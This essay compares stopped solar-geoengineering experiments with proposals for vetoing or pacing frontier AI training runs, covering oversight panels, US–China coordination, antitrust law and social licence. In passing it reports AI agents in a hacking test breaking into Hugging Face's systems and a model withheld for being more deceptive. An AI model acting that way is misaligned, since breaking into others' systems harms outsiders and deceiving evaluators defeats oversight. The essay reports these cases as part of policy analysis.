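Behavioural tests are still useful. They led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor. But comparing a model with the previous one doesn't establish how much deception is safe. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It might set a limit, but the companies would then be setting the standard for their own models.

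The panel would also have to decide what risk to other people is acceptable. Mowshowitz quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks companies should have to guarantee that their training will not interfere with anybody else's systems, however difficult that is. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if the company could pay for it and did, but not if the damage might be unlimited. His standard seems more workable, because no engineer can honestly guarantee that nothing will go wrong, but somebody other than the company would still have to estimate the worst case.

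The criterion on communication would be the easiest to meet. The company could publish the purpose of the run and the kinds of tasks it rewards, and show the technical details only to evaluators. OpenAI has complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and notices like these would help with that, though the company might object that rivals would learn something from them.

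The criterion on applications covers a narrow question and a much broader one. The company can say whether the new model will help design its successor, and can set a date for reviewing that use. It can't predict what very capable AI will do to employment, war or the distribution of power, any more than the SPICE team could predict the political effects of cooling the planet. Altman and Brockman wrote that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A five-member panel with a few weeks to examine one run could not make that decision, so a government would have to make it beforehand.

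Gathering public views takes time. EPSRC postponed the SPICE flight by several months to allow more consultation, and a company that does several runs a year would not wait that long before each one. It could more reasonably pay for independent public discussion of a whole class of runs, such as those that reward finding security flaws. The participants should include people who run systems like Hugging Face's, because they would bear the damage if the agents got out.

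The SPICE panel interviewed the team once, which would have been enough to assess the direct risks of a balloon that would not change between June and October. The model in this example would change every day, so the panel would have to approve the start, look again at agreed checkpoints, and be able to reopen its decision if a test or an alert contradicted the safety case. Halting the run would be quick. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but that its September halt lasted 11 days. If METR is right about how long a full investigation takes, the panel would often have to choose between holding up a very expensive run for weeks and letting it continue before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

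## Where the work went after a stop

Delaying one careful team achieves little if a less careful one carries on in its place. A common complaint about the halted geoengineering tests is that stopping them left the field to start-ups that answer only to their investors. AI companies use a similar argument to explain why they can't slow down alone.

### Start-ups and quiet tests

Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded the American company Make Sunsets in 2022. Its weather balloons carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and burst there, releasing the gas, which forms reflective particles. The company sells "cooling credits" on the theory that each release offsets some warming. By May 2025 it had reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes of the gas (Mathur, 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*). That is far too little to affect the climate, but it is 50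 times the largest release Harvard planned for SCoPEx.

Regulators have objected to the company's work but have not stopped it. The company made its first releases in Mexico without involving the local authorities. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban outdoor solar geoengineering experiments, though SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* says it is unclear whether formal action followed. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025 and began examining whether existing law would let it intervene if the releases grew. Green Prophet (2026), an environmental news site, had found no federal order against the company by December 2026.

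Make Sunsets may run out of money before anyone forbids it. In November 2026 it took in $10,328 and spent $24,904. The investment bank Jefferies told clients in 2024 that a market in cooling credits was unlikely to be viable, partly because carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after a balloon's particles are gone.

Stardust Solutions, a more serious business, has raised $75 million and has not disclosed what its particles are made of. Its investors hope governments will pay it to cool the planet, perhaps by the end of the decade. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter's review of the year, reported that the company planned controlled experiments in the air for April 2026.

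Press reports often say that investors have put more than $115 million into such start-ups. The figure comes from an E&E News count in *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions* (Hiar, 2025), which found $115.8 million across nine companies. The total is a little misleading because about $28.7 million went to Reflect Orbital, whose satellites are meant to light up industrial sites at night and could in theory turn sunlight away instead. The seven companies other than Reflect Orbital and Stardust received about $12 million between them.

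Some tests have had little publicity and no company behind them. In September 2022 Andrew Lockley, an independent British researcher, launched a balloon from south-east England that released a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere. He called the project SATAN, for Stratospheric Aerosol Transport and Nucleation, and the public learned of it six months later from MIT Technology Review. Secrecy is not limited to start-ups, since the Alameda team worked at a public university and kept its larger plans quiet.

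### Whether the stops pushed the work there

The dates only loosely support the complaint. Make Sunsets began the year after Harvard's Swedish flight was called off, but nothing public shows that one led to the other. Stardust received its first $15 million in 2023, before Harvard announced the end of SCoPEx. The leaders of the stopped tests did not move to the start-ups either. Keutsch turned to other research, and Hunt got money from ARIA, the British agency. Keith now runs a centre at the University of Chicago that expects $14.6 million over the next three years, according to SRM360.

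The funding data don't show a simple move into private hands either. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* counts $214 million of funding between 2021 and 2025, 11 times the total for 2011 to 2015. Up to the end of 2025, philanthropists had provided 38% of all known funding, governments 33% and commercial investors 29%. The $154 million promised for 2026 and later comes entirely from philanthropists and governments, although companies may not announce their plans so early. Stardust's investors also want a return, so it seems very unlikely that they would have donated to Harvard instead.

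There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the vetoes selected against researchers who had accepted oversight, even if they did not lead others to avoid it. A funder, a launch company, a committee and a landlord stopped the university tests, but a start-up with its own money and weather balloons needs none of them. One of SCoPEx's leaders also said that the team would be less open next time, which is direct evidence that a public stop can discourage openness. In Mexico, by contrast, a private company's careless releases led the government to announce a ban that would also cover university experiments.

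Opponents of geoengineering reject the complaint. Bruggink, Low and colleagues, who support an international agreement not to use the technology, ask in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why advocates of the research are surprised that somebody wants to sell it. On this view, more university tests would have attracted more investors. That is plausible, since a successful test would make any company selling the technology easier to fund, but it is as hard to prove as the opposite.

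They can also say that the stops helped preserve a norm against going ahead without public consent. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) want societies to have a real choice before technical or political momentum narrows their options. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, and the EU is now offering €35 million for research on how to detect it. The norm also seems to restrain investors. Kim Zou of the research firm Sightline Climate told Hiar that most climate investors see no opportunity in the sector because it has no commercial market. Stardust will have no market if governments stay reluctant.

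It is less clear that the stops led to much deliberation. The public consultation in Sweden never took place, so two and a half years of suspension there brought almost no discussion with the objectors. The norm may be weakening too. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit in Reykjavik that drew more than 250 people from six continents. The organiser attributed the new interest to the failure of climate policy.

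### What nobody learned

After the experiments were stopped, nobody could check the computer models of SPICE's balloon or of chalk's effect on ozone. The Alameda experiment would have shown how salt particles spread in many kinds of weather if it had run for its full 20 weeks. Hunt's mineral-dust experiment for ARIA may answer part of Harvard's question, several years late.

None of the three tests would have settled the most important question, which is how large the particles would grow. Smith (2025), in *Field Experiments*, says that scientists do not know. Particles that grow too large reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out sooner, so their size determines how much material a programme would need, and current models disagree substantially. Smith proposes releasing planeloads of sulphur gas and tracking the plumes around the globe for weeks. The stops delayed the first steps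 towards such an experiment, but its cost, its scale and the need for a willing government would have delayed it anyway.

Smith considers enforced ignorance the weakest part of the case against research, because vulnerable countries will want to know whether they could rely on the technology. This is a strong argument for measuring ozone chemistry, since the results could count against using chalk as easily as for it. It is a weaker argument for testing a hose, because researchers would mostly have learned from SPICE how to build a bigger hose.

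### How soon rivals would catch up with a stopped AI company

Anthropic postponed its next main training run from November to January, which gives some idea of what rivals do when one company slows down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases came before Anthropic announced the delay, so they are no sign that Google was exploiting it, only that Google did not slow down too. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed not to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), an AI newsletter writer.

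Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months, counting from public release, and would add about two because American companies hold their best models back for internal use. Chinese companies keep up partly by following American ones. They train models on the answers of American models (distillation), buy specialised training data more cheaply after a few months, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

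The second estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute found that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relation holds, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose about three months of their lead. Giving up three-quarters would lose them more than six months, which is nearly all of the visible lead.

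A rule that only delayed public release might do even less to help Chinese companies catch up, since they would also wait longer for models to copy. But it would not prevent accidents with unreleased models, such as OpenAI's July break-in.

Most leading developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so roughly the same gap applies to them. A veto over new training would not affect models already published. People could keep adapting those with modest computing power, though they could not easily develop more advanced models than the current best.

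These estimates depend heavily on the lead in chips, and one theft of a model's weights could remove much of the American lead. They also don't show whether the lead would give enough time to make models safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but even that is longer than the American lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years are necessary, so a deal with China probably is too. He works at the AI Futures Project, which wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei and Lifland disagree over China mostly because they disagree about how hard the safety problem is.

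### Coordination among companies

Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, gives the example that a model able to break into software at a certain rate might have to pass specified safety checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Amodei also suggested limits on computing power, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

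Such an agreement would ease the fear of losing customers, investors and researchers to a rival. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) gives this fear as the reason nobody wants to slow down first. OpenAI's charter once went further, promising that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building human-level AI first.

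American competition law, which Alaga and Schuett saw as an obstacle to coordinated pausing, makes this kind of promise legally risky. The Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements, but they treat an agreement among rivals simply to produce less as illegal in itself. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that safety justified its ban on competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. According to Holland & Knight, companies that agreed to slow down together would face a similar problem, while companies that shared safety research but each set their own timetables would be much safer legally. A statute on joint research gives only partial protection.

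Amodei therefore asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the plan would protect established companies such as Anthropic from newcomers. The objection is strong against a broad waiver, which companies could use to hold back products for commercial reasons. A narrower waiver could cover only named safety checks and expire after a year or two, with officials attending the meetings. A law that imposed the limits directly would avoid the problem, since rivals would not have to agree on anything. Amodei considers regulation the most effective method and voluntary standards worth pursuing while Congress is slow.

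### Coordination with China

The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, mainly China's. In an opinion column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha says the essay sets out four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei would meanwhile keep advanced chips from China and crack down on distillation, so he is asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while trying to widen the gap with China.

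The first reactions to the plan were negative. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. But later in September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires much less trust than a limit on training.

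Neither side would accept such a limit unless it could check that the other was complying. Sinha compares two arms control agreements. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which Amodei offers as a model for the speed limit, capped missiles that satellites could count. Satellites cannot detect AI self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

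Limits on chips or computing power would be easier to check, since inspectors can visit buildings and count equipment. But a country could still use its permitted chips for prohibited work or hide a data centre, and Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, with verification as a key part. Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI risk for the US government, says in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt does not yet exist. He expects the two presidents to order a halt anyway after a disaster. It would make sense to develop ways to check before then, whichever agreement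 one prefers.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to test an assumption sceptics often make, that each country gains by racing whatever the other does. The paper is a preprint from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and others, and has not been peer reviewed. In the model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The better choice depends on the gap in ability between the states, the winner's advantage over the loser, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about who can build superintelligence or whether anyone can.

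| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe so much that racing makes no sense |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

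A simplified example, with less uncertainty than in the paper, shows how this works. Two equal states each value a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at minus *C*. If both pause, each has half a chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to win but has a 15% chance of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. That is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 2.3. So if both states believe a catastrophe would be at least two and a half times as bad as victory would be good, neither gains by breaking a joint pause.

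But if the rival is already racing, a state that pauses is certain to lose and still faces the 15% risk, so it does better to race too. This is the Trust world, where verification matters most. In the full model, a racing state may still fail to win, so a high enough cost can make pausing the better choice even against a racing rival.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the loser of the race kept 30% of the value of winning, the threshold in the example would fall from about 2.3 to 1.3. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, it would rise to 9. The 15% figure is based on a reading of expert surveys, in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5% but the estimates for other disasters are higher. A government that accepted only the 5% figure could rationally keep racing.

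*C* is also what leaders believe, not a measured quantity. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings and opinion polls as signs that it is rising. Sinha notes that Trump's remark about winning implies the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for a pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the prize is so large. A country that races through very fast AI progress is also more likely to lose control of its systems, and then it can't use the advantage they give.

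Sinha classes Amodei's plan as Subversion because it assumes that China will not stop. He argues that only a greater Chinese fear of catastrophe would end that situation, and restricting chips would not. This seems too strong, since the gap in ability is one of the model's variables and a laggard with little chance of winning has less reason to race. He is right that sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing could be useful and take little effort, and he complains that Amodei's essay gives the idea one sentence.

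### A veto over one developer and a veto over all

The time a veto buys depends on how far behind the next developer is.

| Who has to stop | Who carries on | How soon they match the stopped models | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Its American rivals, then Chinese companies | A few months at most | A promise, a contract or a supplier's refusal |
| All American frontier companies | Chinese companies | Roughly six to 12 months, then slower progress beyond that | A federal law, or an agreement with antitrust relief |
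| American and Chinese companies | Developers elsewhere, with far fewer advanced chips | Nobody has a good estimate | An agreement that both governments can check |

A veto over one company can prevent the harm that company would have done, even if other companies continue. If somebody had stopped OpenAI's hacking test in July, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face. Stopping SPICE prevented no physical harm, so nearly all the value of stopping it depended on whether others stopped too. The objection that somebody else will do the work anyway is therefore much stronger against a veto over harmless tests than against one over dangerous experiments. It is strongest when the danger comes from a capability existing anywhere, such as the ability to help with biological weapons.

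Geoengineering could escape a partial veto more easily than AI in one respect, because it needs no rare equipment. Smith imagines Chile and New Zealand running a joint field experiment with converted business jets and doubts that the great powers would forbid it. Frontier AI needs tens of thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers, which makes a wide veto more feasible.

A veto that covers every developer also makes mistakes harder to discover. If a reviewer wrongly stops one company, its rivals' results may reveal the error within months, but if every developer stops, nobody can produce that evidence unless the rules allow supervised experiments. The people who impose the stop would therefore have to decide beforehand which experiments to allow.

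## What social licence means for a private AI company

Officials who stopped every AI developer, or let them all continue, would be deciding for billions of people without consulting them. Companies and campaigners often discuss this problem in terms of social licence, which goes beyond legal permission and means that the people affected by an activity continue to accept it. The idea helps explain how opponents with no formal power stopped the geoengineering tests. It is much harder to apply to an AI company, because its work could affect almost anyone.

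### An idea from the mining industry

Mining companies popularised the phrase "social licence" in the late 1990s, after learning that a government permit did not protect a mine from local opposition. *Earning a Social Licence to Operate* (Joyce and Thomson, 2000) gives the example of the Bougainville copper mine in Papua New Guinea, which had to close in the late 1980s. Many writers credit the phrase to Jim Cooney, a Canadian mining executive who used it at a World Bank conference in March 1997. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney explains that companies wanted to manage the political and social risks around their projects, and that opponents of mining later turned the idea into an inviolable principle.

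Vanclay (2026) shows in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* that the phrase is older. A doctoral student applied it to colleges in a thesis she defended in November 1995, and the head of National Australia Bank said in 1996 that banks had only a "tenuous hold" on their social licence. The phrase was vague from the start. Managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition, found none and made up their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

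The usual analysis of social licence, by the consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, describes four levels: withdrawal, acceptance, approval and full identification with a project. People accept a project once they think it legitimate, meaning it follows rules and customs they consider fair. They approve of it once the company has credibility, because it gives honest information and keeps its promises. They identify with it fully only if they trust the company, which means letting it make decisions that could hurt them.

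This explains why Harvard's offer to talk achieved so little in Sweden. The Saami Council did not consider the research legitimate, so accurate information about the balloon could not win it over. AI companies more often have trouble with credibility. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause probably changed few people's views on whether AI should exist, but it gave people a reason to doubt the next pledge.

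### Who grants it and who declares it lost

Nobody in particular issues a social licence. In *The Social Licence to Operate*, Breakey (2023) raises three questions that are already settled for a mining permit: whether the acceptance of distant people who care about the issue should count as well as that of people living nearby, how much opposition is too much, and what a government should do when a company has clearly lost its licence.

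Because the term is vague, companies can claim a social licence for themselves. A company may hold a town-hall meeting, mention a certificate and announce that it has the community's support. Vanclay quotes a British investment columnist who noticed in 1996 that United Utilities, a utility company, had committed itself to principles that included a strong social licence, while going through repeated public controversies and employing an unusually large number of public relations advisers. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, treat the idea as the mining industry's response to opposition that threatened its survival.

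Companies have the opposite complaint, that a few determined opponents can declare the licence lost without having to consider new evidence. Breakey takes this seriously, since communities can be badly informed or selfish, and a noisy minority with good press contacts can pass for the whole community. He also points out that people hold new industries to a higher standard than familiar ones. The philosopher Tim Dare, whom he cites, concludes that a community's acceptance is one consideration among several and cannot settle whether a project should go ahead.

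Breakey still thinks the idea is worth keeping, because companies sometimes capture regulators, and people who cannot afford lawyers need some way to make a government reconsider. This is a good defence of protest, but it does not provide a way to judge when the protesters are right.

SPICE shows how far protest and public opinion can differ. EPSRC postponed the balloon test after a letter from campaigning organisations, but almost all the people in Nick Pidgeon's discussion groups were willing to let it go ahead, although very few were comfortable with using particles to cool the planet. The groups were small, so they are weak evidence of national opinion, but they are the best available evidence of what ordinary people thought after hearing the arguments.

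### The same pattern in three tests

Opponents could not stop the geoengineering tests themselves, so they appealed to bodies that could withhold something the researchers needed. ETC Group's campaign helped to persuade a funder to postpone one test, the Saami Council wrote to a committee and a launch company, and environmental groups lobbied a city council. The funder, committee, company and council all cared about their reputations and would lose very little if the test did not happen.

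Social licence, in Breakey's most common definition, is acceptance by stakeholders, especially local people and those able to disrupt the work or make it less profitable. In practice, a project loses its licence when somebody it depends on decides that supporting it is no longer worth the trouble. Opponents of an AI company therefore need to find people who are able and willing to withhold something it needs.

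### Staff and recruits

AI companies depend on a small number of specialists, who know more about the risks than outsiders do. In a 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable as long as governments did not. The Hill reports that they asked the companies not to enforce silence about risks, and that six of them signed anonymously.

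By July 2026, far more people were willing to sign a statement like *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short text that employees of several AI companies published a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories warned that automated research might push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of that research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

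An early version of the statement listed 1,171 names, and by the start of August the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an outside estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

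The request is poor evidence of staff pressure on employers, because Anthropic's chief executive signed it and it was addressed to a government. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also thought it much too mild. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, somebody would close the bridge at once. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording was deliberate, and that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer important signatories. He is probably right about that, but a request that almost everyone can support commits its signatories to very little.

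The companies' leaders moved toward the letter's position. Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei and Altman both called for slower progress in September. The government, which the signatories had asked for help, did much less. Trump answered the September calls by writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The agreement with China on a hotline for AI incidents comes closest to what the signatories wanted.

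The government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would be the natural place for the tools they asked for. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

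Staff have more power when they refuse to do something specific. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. The case is good evidence that staff can end a project, and that the company can later change its mind when fewer people are paying attention.

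At OpenAI in 2023, the staff used the same power to bring back Altman, whom the board had just dismissed. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so a halt can cost them money and take away interesting work. If the 546 people at Anthropic in the estimate had refused to work on a particular training run, they could probably have delayed it by weeks, but none of the signatories threatened to do that.

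Individual resignations are weaker still. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and called for a pause. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes him as relatively unknown, but his departure helped start the public argument that Amodei and Altman soon joined. David Robinson, a leader of OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn and said that the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". People who resign can speak more freely, but the company keeps the project and no longer has them there to object. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had even less choice about when to speak.

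Recruits can refuse to join a company too, and companies compete hard for the best researchers. But a boycott would mostly attract people who worry about safety, and a company that hired only people without such worries would be less likely to stop a dangerous run.

### Customers, investors and insurers

In the clearest case of a customer punishing an AI company, the customer objected to the company's caution. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. Even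 pressure from such a powerful customer did not make Anthropic drop its limits, and it was still fighting the label in court in October.

That warning appeared in the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October before selling shares to the public. A share offering looks like an ideal moment for opponents, because the company needs investors to think well of it and securities law requires it to disclose its risks. The many risks Anthropic disclosed included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

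A prospectus protects only the people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company counted harm to others mainly as a possible cost to itself. He directs a register of 103 AI risks and the people harmed by them, including Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing material. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document for such people, a "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit with a wider purpose, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue over that balance. The second document would tell the public more, but people outside the company could respond only by complaining.

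Investors may also push a company to move faster after it goes public. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay to its next training run, which is slight evidence against this. But one morning's trading is a poor guide to what investors would tolerate after a year of delays.

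Insurers have the best reason to ask about a disaster before it happens. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may not have the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers could not stop a training run by refusing cover, because no law requires AI developers to have it. American nuclear plants cannot operate without liability cover, under a law that also limits what their owners would have to pay. A similar rule for AI would give insurers a veto, but they might refuse everyone, or Congress might cap the companies' liability so low that insurers stopped caring how safe the work was.

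Elected officials can do more than any of these groups because they can forbid the work by law. They also respond quickly to voters, as the local pauses on data centres show. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that changing attitudes to data centres could affect its access to electricity and water. So far this pressure has affected the data centres themselves but hardly affected the training runs inside them.

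### What polls can show

Polls include the views of people who aren't vocal, but the results depend heavily on the question. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development. The question was fairly good because it gave a drawback for each option, but it didn't mention that China might get ahead, the drawback of slower development that Trump talks about most.

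The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute has an interest in this result, and "proven safe" is a hard condition to oppose, but the gap is so wide that different wording would probably not reverse it.

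Both surveys came before the break-ins of 2026. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), an opinion column against slowing AI down, cites more recent figures from a Pew survey, in which 67% of Americans did not trust the government to regulate AI and 60% did not trust the companies. The column gives neither the survey's wording nor its sample, so the figures should be treated with caution. If they are roughly right, the public doubts both the companies that want a licence and the government that might grant one on its behalf.

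None of these surveys measured consent. Most people have little idea what a training run is, and they can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up. A poll can show that companies lack public approval for developing AI quickly, but not whether people would object to a particular run once they had heard what it was for.

### No Kiruna to ask

Harvard could at least have identified the people to talk to in Kiruna, and Alameda's residents could attend a council meeting. An AI company's only neighbours are the people near its data centres, but its models could harm people who live far from them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have attacked almost any organisation connected to the internet, and a biological weapon made with a model's help could kill people who had never used the model.

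Stilgoe argues that researchers should treat a new technology as an experiment on society and ask who the participants are and whether they have consented. Consent was a fairly abstract question for SPICE, because the water would have evaporated before reaching the ground. It is much more pressing for AI tests that have already harmed outsiders who never agreed to take part.

People who use a chatbot consent to that product, not to whatever the company develops next, though a company could argue that its hundreds of millions of users amount to broader consent. The halted geoengineering experiment, a balloon carrying a kilogram of chalk, had no customers to defend it. AI companies do, and familiarity may give them some of the easy acceptance that Breakey thinks established industries enjoy and new ones lack.

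Some AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's ideas. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later used one of the principles, on being accessible to people with disabilities, in its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should answer contested questions, and changed some of its rules. These exercises affected how chatbots behave, but they did not let participants say that the company shouldn't train the next model.

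Governments have asked broader questions. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for several weekends to discuss AI and pass their views to European officials. Such an assembly avoids the problem of the noisy minority because nobody can volunteer for it. Its members hear evidence before they decide, but the officials could ignore their conclusions.

Supporters of geoengineering research have considered something similar. UC Davis School of Law's *Even Research Into Tinkering With the Sky to Fight Climate Change* describes consultations in which ordinary people in several places would debate the same questions and vote on prepared answers. The article, written by someone who served on a National Academies committee on the subject, expresses the hope that public engagement would build "the social license to enable the research". This wording illustrates a common problem,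 which is that people consulted in order to enable research may reasonably suspect, as the Saami Council did, that a refusal would be ignored.

### What would make it a licence

A licence, unlike public relations, requires someone who can refuse it, a stated question and a way to revoke it. Ireland's change to its abortion law met all three conditions. Parliament put the issue to an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, the assembly recommended a change, and voters, who could have rejected it, approved it in a 2018 referendum.

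| Process | Who could refuse | The question | How consent could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish abortion vote, 2018 | Voters | Whether to remove a constitutional ban | Another referendum |
| Alameda, 2024 | The city council | Whether spraying on the Hornet could resume | Another vote, or the lease |
| Kiruna, 2021 | The launch company and Harvard's committee, but not the Saami Council | Whether an equipment test could fly | Refusal of a later flight |
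| Belgian panel, 2024 | Nobody | What Europeans want from AI | No means |
| Anthropic's consultation, 2023 | Nobody | Which rules a chatbot should follow | No means |

A similar process for frontier AI would need a narrower question than whether AI is good for humanity. A legislature could ask a randomly chosen assembly whether companies may let AI systems design their successors without a person approving each major step, and promise beforehand to vote on the assembly's answer. Any permission could expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it. Companies would then have to ask for renewal, so opponents would not have to campaign every time they wanted the question reopened.

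The members would also need information that only the companies have. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the July letter, he wrote that the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions about the pace of AI if they don't know how fast it is moving or what the risks are. Embedded evaluators could supply some of this information, if their agreements let them speak to an assembly as freely as to a company's board.

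Even then, an American assembly could not consent for Kenyans or the Saami, and few governments would give a foreign assembly a veto over their own companies. An assembly could also be wrong. A public that likes its chatbots might approve a run that the evaluators thought dangerous, so its approval should never replace a safety review. Dare's objection applies here, because people can consent only to a risk that somebody has honestly described to them, and nobody can yet say how likely a new model is to escape.
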